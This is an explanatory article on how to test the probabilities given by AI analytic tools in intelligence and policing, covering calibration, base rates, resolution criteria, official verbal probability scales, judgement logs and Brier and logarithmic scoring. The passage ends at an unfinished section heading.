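# AI decision support in intelligence and investigation: how to test its probabilities and catch confident errors

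## What these systems do and what makes a probability good

Intelligence agencies and police forces work from incomplete information. An intelligence analyst pieces together reports, intercepts and photographs to tell a government what a rival state is doing. A detective uses phone records and witness statements to find out who committed a crime. Analytic-support systems are software that helps analysts and detectives reach a judgement by searching, matching, summarising, drafting or estimating probabilities. Many of these systems now use artificial intelligence, and their output is rarely certain. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, warned that AI systems produce probabilistic calculations and that incomplete or skewed data make them prone to error. People who rely on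 these systems therefore need a way to tell whether a probability is good.

### Three kinds of system

Language-model assistants summarise and draft text. A language model is an AI system, such as the one behind a chatbot, that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in text. A detective who has seized a suspect's phone might load 40,000 messages into such an assistant and ask for two pages on every mention of a certain warehouse. These assistants are attractive because investigators have so much material to read. An average fraud case now contains over four million documents, according to the UK government's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. PoliceAI, a national centre for England and Wales that opened in June 2026, plans to pilot tools in up to ten forces to triage and summarise digital evidence. In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the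 UK government promises the tools to every force in 2027.

The spy agencies disclose less. Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, told an audience in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) presents this as a report produced with no human involvement. Defense One's longer account of the speech, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), reports only that Ellis said AI was used to generate it. The "coworkers" in that headline, which would help analysts draft their key judgements, are planned for the coming years. For Britain, a study by the campaign group Privacy International, *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*, says only that the agencies probably use AI to summarise, translate and profile.

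Police use of AI to draft documents that may end up in court has already run into trouble. Several British forces began using commercial tools for court statements before anyone had finished assessing the tools, according to a Financial Times report cited in IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, and the head of PoliceAI told forces to pause. Connecticut's chief prosecutor imposed a moratorium on AI-drafted police reports, according to Mahony's *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software*. But officers in several New Jersey towns now rely on AI to draft incident reports, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026).

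Forecasting systems estimate what will happen. For The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, the American think-tank RAND used its new system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting, to estimate the chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. The system's estimate was 20%, higher than many experts would put it. The system worked without classified intelligence, and nobody vetted its inputs and outputs, though people customarily do this when a government agency commissions a forecast.

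Governments and international bodies regularly use two older systems, VIEWS and CAST. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted VIEWS, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, from the conflict-data non-profit ACLED. CAST predicts the number of violent events in each four-week period, as ACLED's *CAST methodology* explains. VIEWS predicts deaths up to 36 months ahead and, according to PRIO's *VIEWS* project page, the likelihood that fighting will pass a given threshold. A count alone doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (2025), a journal article on forecasting war deaths, argues that a range of possible outcomes with probabilities serves policymakers better than a single number.

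The third kind of system matches or ranks people and records. A camera outside a station compares each passing face with a list of wanted people and alerts an officer when two images are similar enough. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the use of facial recognition and automated number-plate recognition, funding for 40 more live facial recognition units, and a trial that matches footwear evidence against a national database. Such systems usually produce a similarity score or an ordered list of candidates. The score measures how alike two images are, though a score of 0.9 is easily misread as a 90% chance that the camera has found the right man. Turning the score into a probability requires further information, in particular how many people who are not on the list walk past.

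### Future events and unknown facts

Intelligence analysts are sometimes asked about the future, such as whether a regime will fall by December, but many of their questions are about facts that already exist and that the person asking does not know, such as what is in a container or who fired a shot. William Martin, the pen name of a CIA counterintelligence analyst, treats intelligence in *AI and expertise* as the work of reducing this kind of uncertainty. Martin's examples are a policymaker who cannot sit in on another country's foreign-policy deliberations and a military planner who cannot inspect an enemy's missiles firsthand. The preprint *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) describes analysts as judging what might have happened, what might be happening and what might yet happen, and only the last of these is forecasting.

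An inspector can give a probability that a container holds contraband even though the fact is already settled, because the number describes what she knows, and she has not looked inside. Some people say the probability must already be 100% or zero, but if someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand, 50% is still the right figure for everyone who cannot see it. The inspector's probabilities can be tested the same way as a forecaster's, by opening all the containers to which she gave 70% and checking whether about 70% of them hold contraband.

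The outcomes of most forecasts become public with time, but an unknown fact may never be established, or it may come out through a process that the system itself influenced. If a face match leads to an arrest and then helps to convict, the conviction is poor independent evidence that the match was right. Tests can also mislead, because someone may already have recorded the answer and the system may have had access to it. Questions about causes are even harder to check. In a study by Hughes and colleagues, national security decision-makers had more confidence in AI to identify events than to work out why they occurred.

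### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an analyst gives 70% to each of 100 claims and about 70 of them prove true, she is calibrated at that level. If only 50 prove true, she is overconfident, because her probabilities are more extreme than the outcomes justify. She is also overconfident if events she gives a 5% chance happen 20% of the time.

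Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate cases that turn out true from those that turn out false. One way to measure it is the chance that a randomly drawn true case had a higher probability than a randomly drawn false one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

A forecaster can have either quality without the other. Suppose 20 containers arrive at a port, five of them hold contraband, and three inspectors give probabilities before anyone opens a container.

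| Inspector | Probabilities given | What the containers held | Calibrated? | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% for all 20 | Contraband in 5 of 20 | Yes | 50% |
| B | 99% for five, 90% for fifteen | Contraband in all of the five, none of the fifteen | No, badly overconfident | 100% |
| C | 80% for five, 7% for fifteen | Contraband in 4 of the five, 1 of the fifteen | Yes | 87% |

Inspector A has looked up the base rate, which is how often something is true in the relevant group before considering evidence about the particular case. A quarter of such containers hold contraband, so A writes 25% every time. These probabilities are well calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which container to open.

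Inspector B has ranked the containers perfectly, so a customs officer with time to open only five would find all the contraband by following B's list. An officer who took B's probabilities at face value would open all 20, expecting contraband in at least 18, and would find it in five. Whether B's fault matters depends on the use. A ranking is enough for deciding where to look first, but a decision to raid, arrest or bomb depends on how likely the claim is to be true. B's fault is also easier to repair than A's, because a rule learned from past outcomes could lower the 90% towards zero, while no rule can turn A's identical figures into a ranking.

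Inspector C makes mistakes but is the most useful of the three to someone who must act on the numbers. Scoring rules take account of both qualities at once. One example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1.

Published track records often show only one of these qualities. PRIO (2025) supports its claim of a strong record for VIEWS by noting that the system correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. This is evidence of discrimination but not of calibration, since a system could name the right countries and still be far wrong about how likely each war was to escalate. The ranking also needs to be compared with a simple baseline. Wars tend to continue, and ACLED's chief data scientist told The Economist that past conflict is the best predictor of conflict, so repeating last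 year's list of the ten deadliest countries would also get many right. Predicting a war in a country at peace is harder. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit finds VIEWS and CAST useful once strife is under way, but regards all the models as unreliable at predicting new wars.

### Base rates and the weight of evidence

Evidence about the particular case should move a probability away from the base rate, and the likelihood ratio measures how far. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If a port scanner sounds an alarm for 80% of containers with contraband and 4% of clean ones, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 80 divided by 4, or 20. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and should not change the probability, however striking it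 looks.

The rule for combining the two is short if one works in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

At a port where 50 in every 1,000 containers hold contraband, the odds before an alarm are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. An alarm multiplies those odds by 20, which gives 20 to 19, or a probability of about 51%. Counting containers gives the same answer. The scanner sounds for 40 of the 50 containers with contraband and 38 of the 950 clean ones, so 40 of its 78 alarms are correct.

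If the same scanner is moved to a port where only one container in 1,000 holds contraband, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 999, the odds after it are 20 to 999, and the probability of contraband is about 2%. The scanner is as accurate as before, and its alarm sounds the same. An officer who reads every alarm as "probably contraband" would be about right at the first port, but would be wrong about 49 times out of 50 here.

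Matching systems often have this problem because they search large groups for a few people. Suppose a camera wrongly flags one in 10,000 innocent faces, and 50,000 innocent shoppers pass it along with one wanted man, whom it correctly flags. The officer gets about six alerts, five of them false. A match has a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, yet any single alert is still more likely to be wrong than right. The alerts are useful because they narrow 50,001 people down to about six, but they do not justify the statement "the system identified the suspect".

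### Confident wrong conclusions

A confident wrong conclusion is a false claim that someone holds or reports with high probability, whether or not they state a number. Language models often write in flat declarative sentences, which readers will take as close to certain. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Police Professional, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot gave West Midlands Police an account of disorder at a football match that never took place.

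Such an error may be serious, and someone should find out how it happened. Taken alone, though, it proves nothing about calibration. A sound 95% judgement fails one time in twenty; that is what 95% means. An analyst who makes 20 sound and unrelated judgements at that level has a 64% chance of getting at least one of them wrong. An agency that issues 2,000 will be wrong about 100 times, with great confidence on each occasion, and its calibration will be perfect. (A claim made at 100% is the exception, since a single failure refutes it.)

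A single failure is evidence of overconfidence if an auditor drew the judgement at random. If 95% claims fail 5% of the time in a sound system and 50% of the time in an overconfident one, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of overconfidence. But confident errors usually become public because they are errors, not through random draws. A large agency would produce some whether its system were sound or not, so the news that one exists has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

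A pattern of errors can be evidence that a source is miscalibrated. If five out of 20 unrelated judgements at 95% turn out false, chance is a poor explanation, because a calibrated source would have at least that many failures only about once in 400 sets. Three failures are weaker evidence, since a calibrated source would do at least that badly about one time in 13. These figures hold only if the judgements can fail independently. Twenty conclusions that all rest on one informant will be right or wrong together, so they should count as closer to one judgement. The auditor also has to count the successes, which newspapers rarely report.

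A single correct forecast is weak evidence that a system's probabilities are good. CAST correctly predicted that the Brazilian state of Ceará would see two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023, but an evaluator can learn almost nothing from that without checking its forecasts for other states and months. Similarly, whether the government in Tehran is still standing on 1 January 2027 will not show whether RAND's 20% forecast for Iran was right. An evaluator would have to gather the other events to which the system gave about 20% and check whether roughly a fifth of them happened.

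## Putting the question and the answer in a form that can be checked

On 1 March a minister asks her intelligence staff, "Is the militia preparing to attack?" The militia holds the east bank of a river, and her government has a consulate in a town on the west bank. If an analyst passed her question to a language model, nobody could score the answer, because "preparing" and "attack" are undefined and there is no deadline.

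The staff need to write resolution criteria in advance. These state what will count as the event having happened, the date by which it must happen, and whose report will settle whether it did.

### From a request to a question

It helps to start with the minister's decision, which is whether to pull out the consulate's staff. An evacuation takes two weeks, so she needs to know whether this town will be attacked in the next few weeks.

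The staff then have to separate "preparing" from "attack". Any preparations are already under way on 1 March and the militia is trying to hide them, while an attack would be a future event. A militia can prepare for months as a bluff, so a single probability cannot cover both.

"Attack" is still too vague, since it could mean one sniper or 3,000 men. The staff settle on fighting between the militia and government troops inside the town limits, before the end of 31 March. They choose ACLED's conflict database to decide whether it happened. ACLED corrects old entries as new reports arrive, so they also set the date when they will check the database. Finally, they agree what to do if gunmen storm the town and nobody can say who sent them.

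| Question | Event | Deadline | Who settles it | If the outcome is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground attack | Militia fighters and government troops fight inside the town limits | End of 31 March, local time | ACLED's data as they stand on 30 April | If ACLED lists the attackers as unidentified, two analysts who took no part in the forecast decide. If they disagree, the question is void. |
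| Shelling | Ten or more militia shells or rockets land inside the town limits in one day | End of 31 March, local time | The consulate's incident log | If the consulate has closed, UN monitors' daily reports replace its log. |
| Bridging gear | The militia has bridging equipment within 10 km of the river | True or false on 1 March | A review, by 31 May, of all aerial images from that week | If cloud hid more than half the area, the question is void. |

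A test also has to count void questions, the ones nobody can settle. A militia that means to attack will probably hide its bridging gear better than one that doesn't, so the void questions may include a disproportionate number of cases where the claim was true. Leaving out these hard cases could make a system look better or worse than it is.

Official standards require some of what makes a judgement checkable. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets the rules for British analysts, calls in the Common Analytical Standards (2025) for judgements that could prove false, each with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, tells analysts in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, to address the likelihood, timing and nature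 of an outcome. Neither body tells analysts to state in advance who will rule on the outcome or what to do if it is unclear. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that forecasting methods, including structured question design, can be added to the American standards without replacing them.

### What narrow questions leave out

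The minister was worried about more than ground fighting inside the town limits by 31 March. The militia might cross the river on 2 April, mine the only road out, or kidnap the consul. A perfectly calibrated system could give a 5% chance of such fighting and still leave her badly prepared for any of these.

Asking several related questions recovers some of this. The shelling question covers an attack from a distance, and the staff could add the same ground-attack question with a deadline of 30 June, or one about the road. Each is narrow enough to settle, and together they cover more of her concern, though never all of it. The staff still need a written assessment of what the militia's commander wants and what might change his mind.

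Clusters also let an evaluator catch mistakes before anything has happened. An attack by 31 March is also an attack by 30 June, so a system that gives 20% to the earlier deadline and 15% to the later one has contradicted itself. The bridging question allows a finer check. Suppose the system gives a 30% chance that the gear is there, a 50% chance of a ground attack if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of a ground attack must then be

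0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.22, or 22%.

If the system answers 35% when asked about the attack directly, at least one of its four figures is wrong. Agreement among the figures proves much less, because a system can be consistent and still be wrong. Answers about one militia also tend to be right or wrong together, as do conclusions that rest on one informant.

### The trouble with "serious possibility"

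A precise question can still get a vague answer. In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. They concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

Sherman Kent describes what happened next in his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had presided over the text. A few days after it appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the board had meant. Kent said his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

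The phrase misled its readers, and it also kept its writers from noticing that they disagreed about whether an attack was more likely than not. The invasion never came, but that couldn't show whether the estimate was any good, because the estimate contained no number. Analysts who approve a paragraph drafted by a language model can also disagree without noticing, each reading their own odds into its words.

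Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They abandoned their first chart, which had 11 grades of probability, because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not notice them. The second had five, running from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). They wanted to reserve "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and to use it without modifiers, which would have ruled out "serious possibility".

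### The two official scales

Both governments now publish a scale of this kind. The American one is in Directive 203, which is dated 2 January 2015 in the Federation of American Scientists' list of directives. ODNI has since made only technical amendments to the directive. Britain's scale began in the early 2000s at Defence Intelligence, which has also used it in public updates on the war in Ukraine. The current British bands are in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

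| US terms | US band | Nearest UK term | UK band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
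| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The scales look alike and mostly are, but they part in the middle. An analyst who thinks an event 40% likely should write "unlikely" in Washington and "realistic possibility" in London, and a minister who sees both reports may well think that the allies disagree. For an even chance the American has a term and the Briton has none. (Kent would have disliked "realistic possibility", which modifies the word he wanted left alone.)

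The British bands also have gaps between them. The 22% chance of a ground attack falls between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely", so a British analyst has to round it up or down. The American bands meet at the ends, so 80% is both "likely" and "very likely". An evaluator who turns the words back into numbers needs to know which scale the author used, and should expect to lose information with either one. The American "likely", for example, covers both 56% and 79%.

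British police analysts use the same yardstick as the intelligence agencies. The College of Policing's *Delivering effective analysis* describes it as the agreed UK standard for intelligence analysis. In the United States, ODNI's directive excludes purely law-enforcement information, so detectives there may have no official scale.

A scale also helps only if people use it. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. This is one person's memory, not a count, but it is a reason to check whether "likely" in archived assessments follows the official bands before scoring the assessments against them.

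### How people and language models read the words

For more than half a century, researchers have asked people what such words mean to them. In the same issue of the CIA's journal as Kent's article, Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions. Later work has found somewhat more agreement. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies covering 52 expressions, which found that different groups of people broadly agreed on most of them, with the notable exception of "possible".

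Individuals can differ even when groups agree on average. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects the human results. In a 1967 study, people gave "likely" an average of 72%, well inside both official bands. But in a 1982 study, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%, so about a quarter were at 85% or above, which both governments call something stronger than "likely".

How people read a probability word also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises experiments in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. When the experimenters held the base rate fixed, people took the word to mean a higher probability if the consequences were more severe. An attack on a town is both rare and severe, so one effect lowers the probability people infer and the other raises it. The analyst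 who writes "unlikely" therefore can't easily predict what probability the minister will infer.

Language models add a further distortion. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, earlier researchers found that models turn probability words into numbers much as people do, but that a model's prior belief about the statement skews the number. People show the same bias much less strongly. Suppose an informant reports that an attack is "likely", and a model that considers such attacks implausible changes this to "possible" in its summary. An analyst who also knows that attacks are rare will then discount the report a second time. A simple test is to give the system reports that are identical except for the claim, using both plausible and implausible claims, and see whether it gives the same probability word the same number each time.

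When the system is writing, a developer can avoid much of this by getting a number from it first and using a fixed table to convert that number into words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes this approach, matching levels of model confidence to hedging phrases using a meta-analysis of how people read 35 expressions. The table makes the wording consistent but doesn't correct a wrong number.

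### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Official reports often give a second rating, called analytic confidence, beside the probability. It describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are, separate from how likely the event is. PHIA has British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is.

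The two can diverge. Staff in two more towns on the river, one to the north and one to the south, might give the same 10% chance of an attack in March. Drones photograph the militia's camps around the northern town every day, and an informant reports from inside. Another day's pictures might move the figure to 9% or 12%. The staff in the south have no coverage, and their 10% is the base rate for militias in that position. They think a clear photograph would have a one-in-six chance of showing assault boats, which would raise the probability to 45%. If it showed none, the probability would fall to 3%.

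The southern figures still average out at today's 10%:

1/6 × 45% + 5/6 × 3% = 10%

The estimates the staff might reach after seeing the photograph must average out to their current estimate, because if they expected the photograph to raise it on average, they should raise it now. The northern judgement deserves high confidence and the southern one low confidence. The minister might therefore sensibly wait a day for a photograph of the south, but would gain almost nothing by waiting for one of the north.

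The two ratings are not wholly independent, though. A 2019 critique published by the National Intelligence University (NIU), which teaches American intelligence staff, calls it nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and add that confidence is low. If there is a one-in-four chance that the next photograph will lower the probability of invasion to 50%, today's probability can be no higher than 87.5%, even if every other possible photograph would raise it to 100%. When a system reports 97% based on one weak source, that figure is probably wrong.

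ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. NIU found that the confusion persisted despite this rule, that agencies disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". AI developers add to the confusion by using "confidence" for the probability that a model's answer is correct, which is a likelihood. An evaluator who sees a "high-confidence" output should find out which of the two the vendor means.

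### Should the answer be a number?

The main objection to numbers is false precision. PHIA says it uses words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a reader might take "55%" as more exact than it is. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that even seven bands are too fine and proposes four. The worry is stronger with software, since a language model can produce "63.4%" as easily as "about 60%".

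A second objection is that many readers want only the general idea, and precision is lost on them however carefully the analyst supplies it. Kent called this the telling point of his opponents, the "poets".

*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) draws on declassified files to describe how the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried expressing probabilities as numbers in 1976. From January, the agency put percentages in selected reports to show how probable each judgement was, and letters from A to C to show confidence in the sources. It then asked 750 readers for their views. Of the 128 who replied, a majority favoured the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the agency extended percentages to all major judgements in one of its main product lines, and it continued the practice until at least August 1977.

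This is decent evidence that some readers accept numbers, but weaker evidence that most want them, because five in six never replied and people who like a novelty are more likely to answer a survey about it. Another study in 1977, based on interviews with 97 producers and consumers of intelligence, found no great demand for explicit scales. Marchio thinks the experiment ended chiefly because the officials who had pushed for it left, though some of its own analysts had also warned that percentages could make a hunch look more precise than it was.

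Nobody seems to have checked whether the DIA's percentages were calibrated, so we can't tell from the trial whether their precision was false. Don Mathis, a DIA analyst in those years, told Marchio that percentages had not always worked well, partly because the agency failed to track accuracy consistently. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, argued in 2011 that without numbers, analysts cannot communicate their conclusions clearly or evaluate their accuracy over time.

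That argument is hard to rebut, and rounding deals with much of the objection. An agency can round to the nearest 5% or give a range, and it can test whether finer figures are useful by checking whether rounding makes the scores worse. A verbal scale doesn't avoid the problem, since each official term has percentages attached to it.

Others fear that policymakers will misuse numbers, by quoting "70%" as a licence to act or blaming the analysts when the other 30% happens. Evidence on this is scarce, but putting an estimate in words does not prevent misuse. Just Security reports that in 2025 the US National Intelligence Council judged it unlikely that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua inside the United States, which contradicted the White House. The chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence told the council to revise the assessment so that nobody could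 use it against the director or the president. The revised version had softer language but the same judgement. Officials might have pressed just as hard for a different percentage, but a change from, say, 25% to 40% would have been easy to see.

Much of the dispute is about what the minister should read, and an agency can decide that separately from what it keeps on file. It can send her "unlikely" and record the 22% that the evaluator needs.

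### The judgement log

A judgement log is a record of each judgement, made before anyone knows the outcome. PHIA already expects analysts to keep a fully referenced version of every product, including significant evidence against its conclusions, and to record the methods they used. For an AI system the record has to go further, because a vendor can update a model without changing its name, and a small change in wording can change the answer. The entry for the ground attack might look like this:

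| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Ground attack, with the full resolution criteria |
| Probability | 22%, sent to the minister as "unlikely" (US scale) |
| Analytic confidence | Low: no informant, and cloud over the camps since 20 February |
| Time | 1 March, 14:20 |
| Evidence available | List of the 46 documents supplied, with the date of each; web search off |
| System version | Model name, exact version and settings |
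| Prompt | Full text, including any standing instructions |
| Changes by people | System gave 30%; analyst lowered it to 22%, with her reason |
| Outcome | Blank until 30 April |

The system's probability and the analyst's need to be recorded separately, or nobody will be able to tell later which was better calibrated. The list of evidence shows an auditor what information was available to the system at 14:20. The agency can also consult the list when it has to tell decision-makers what part AI played. Hughes and colleagues want official guidance on this kind of disclosure.

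Staff should log every run, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. An analyst who asks ten times and files the answer she likes has recorded her own judgement as the system's. Staff should decide beforehand whether to use the first answer or the average of all ten.

A Cipher Brief article gives an example of a forecast without such a record. It reports that ChatGPT, when asked how likely Russia and Ukraine were to reach a peace deal, answered "Possible (30–50%)". The article gives no deadline, definition of a deal, model version or full prompt. If the two countries sign a ceasefire in three years, nobody will be able to tell whether that answer was good.

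## Scoring a record of judgements

Once the deadlines have passed and someone has recorded the outcomes, a judgement log is a list of probabilities with "true" or "false" beside each. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose an analyst's log contains 100 settled judgements and only three different probabilities.

| Probability stated | Judgements | Turned out true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
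| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 10% | 60 | 8 | 13% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

This is a calibration table. If she were perfectly calibrated, the last column would match the first, apart from some chance variation. Her 90% claims came true only 70% of the time, so she looks overconfident, at least at the highest probabilities. An evaluator would score an AI system's log the same way.

### The Brier score

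The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Each judgement costs

(stated probability − outcome)²

A 90% claim costs 0.01 if it comes true (an outcome of 1) and 0.81 if it doesn't (an outcome of 0). A 50% claim costs 0.25 either way. The analyst's costs are:

- 90% claims: 14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 = 5.00
- 50% claims: 20 × 0.25 = 5.00
- 10% claims: 8 × 0.81 + 52 × 0.01 = 7.00

The total is 17.00 over 100 judgements, which gives a Brier score of 0.170. A perfect score is zero, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.250. Thirty of the 100 claims were true, so someone who gave this base rate of 30% for every claim would score 0.210. The analyst did better than that, so her judgements contain some information about the particular cases.

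### Why honesty pays

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can expect her best score only by stating what she really believes. The Brier score has this property. Suppose the analyst believes a claim is 70% likely but is tempted to write 90%, because it sounds more decisive. By her own reckoning, she should expect these costs:

- Writing 70%: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21
- Writing 90%: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

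Writing 50% to be safe would also give her an expected penalty of 0.25. Misstating a belief increases the expected penalty by the square of the difference between the belief and the probability written, as *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) sets out. Here that increase is 0.2², or 0.04.

Absolute error, which is the same gap without the squaring, lacks this property, and *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives it as an example of an improper score. If the analyst believes the probability is 70% and writes 70%, her expected absolute error is 0.42. If she writes 100%, it falls to 0.30, so an agency that graded its staff this way would teach them to claim certainty.

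Another common measure is the share of judgements on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes it as proper but not strictly proper. An analyst can't raise her expected score by misstating her belief, but she scores the same for 51% as for 99%, so the measure gives her no reason to choose the number carefully once she has picked a side.

### What a confident error costs

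The other widely used rule, the logarithmic score, is also strictly proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The two rules differ most when a confident claim turns out to be false.

| Probability given to a claim that proved false | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
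| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

Raising the probability assigned to a false claim from 90% to 99.9% increases the Brier penalty only a little, but it adds 4.6 to the logarithmic penalty, or 2.3 for each extra nine (using natural logarithms).

The analyst's logarithmic score is 0.531 and the base rate's is 0.611, so she beats the base rate under both rules. If she had written 99% instead of 90% beside her top 20 claims, of which 14 were true, her Brier score would be 0.179, still better than the base rate's 0.210. But her logarithmic score would be 0.655, worse than the base rate's. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so an evaluator has to choose a rule that suits the use.

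The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare events. Suppose the true chance of a coup in some country this month is one in 1,000. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that the Brier score then favours a flat 0% over any forecast above 0.2%. A system that always gave 0% would therefore be expected to score better than one that gave 0.3%. The paper describes the Brier score as suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous, which is not the case in a warning office.

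With the logarithmic score, though, one false claim at 100% makes the average infinite, however good the other 5,000 judgements were. Evaluators can avoid this by limiting probabilities to between, say, 0.1% and 99.9%, but those limits then set the penalty for the worst errors. It is simpler to report the Brier score together with a list of every false claim made at 95% or above.

Neither rule accounts for the consequences of an error. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, note that the Brier score penalizes overprediction and underprediction equally, and that an analyst whose only mistake was failing to predict World War III should not expect praise.

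### Splitting the score

An analyst can score badly because her numbers are too extreme, because she cannot tell true claims from false ones, or because the questions are hard to call. The Brier score can be split accordingly:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Base-rate uncertainty is the base rate times its complement, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. The other two terms come from the calibration table. Calibration error is the squared gap between each row's stated probability and the share that proved true, averaged over all the judgements. Discrimination is the squared gap between each row's share and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way.

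| Stated | Judgements | Share true | Squared gap from stated probability | Squared gap from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 70% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 |
| 50% | 20 | 40% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 60 | 13.3% | 0.0011 | 0.0278 |
| Average over 100 judgements | | | 0.0107 | 0.0507 |

The parts add up: 0.2100 − 0.0507 + 0.0107 = 0.1700.

Poor calibration accounts for little of the analyst's score. If she had written 70%, 40% and 13% instead of 90%, 50% and 10%, she would have scored 0.159, the best score she could get by changing only the probabilities she gave her three groups. Her discrimination equals only 24% of the base-rate uncertainty. She would need better sources or analysis to improve much further.

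Base-rate uncertainty depends on the questions, not on who answers them. It peaks at 0.25, when half the claims are true, and is close to zero when almost none are. Someone forecasting whether it will rain in a desert can therefore get an excellent Brier score with no skill. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with Phoenix and St. Louis. A vendor's score of 0.08 on one set of questions and an agency's 0.17 on another can't be compared without knowing what forecasting the base rate would have scored on each set. Even then, one set may have been harder.

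### How much 100 judgements can show

Fourteen of the analyst's 20 claims at 90% were true. Using the usual 95% interval, that result is compatible with an underlying rate of about 48% to 85%. The same calculation gives 22% to 61% for her 50% claims and 7% to 24% for her 10% claims. Those two ranges include the probabilities she stated, so the gaps between those probabilities and her results could easily be luck.

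The top row is different, because 90% lies outside its range. A calibrated analyst would get 14 or fewer out of 20 right only about once in 90 tries. So there is fair evidence that she is overconfident there, but very little about how badly. When she writes 90%, her minister can't tell whether to read it as 85% or 50%. With ten times as many judgements, 140 true out of 200, the range would run from 63% to 76%, which is about a third as wide.

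Chance also inflates calibration error. A perfectly calibrated analyst who used the same three probabilities equally often would still show an average error of about 0.004 over 100 judgements, because the shares in each row rarely match the stated probabilities exactly. A good part of the 0.0107 may therefore be noise.

### Expected calibration error

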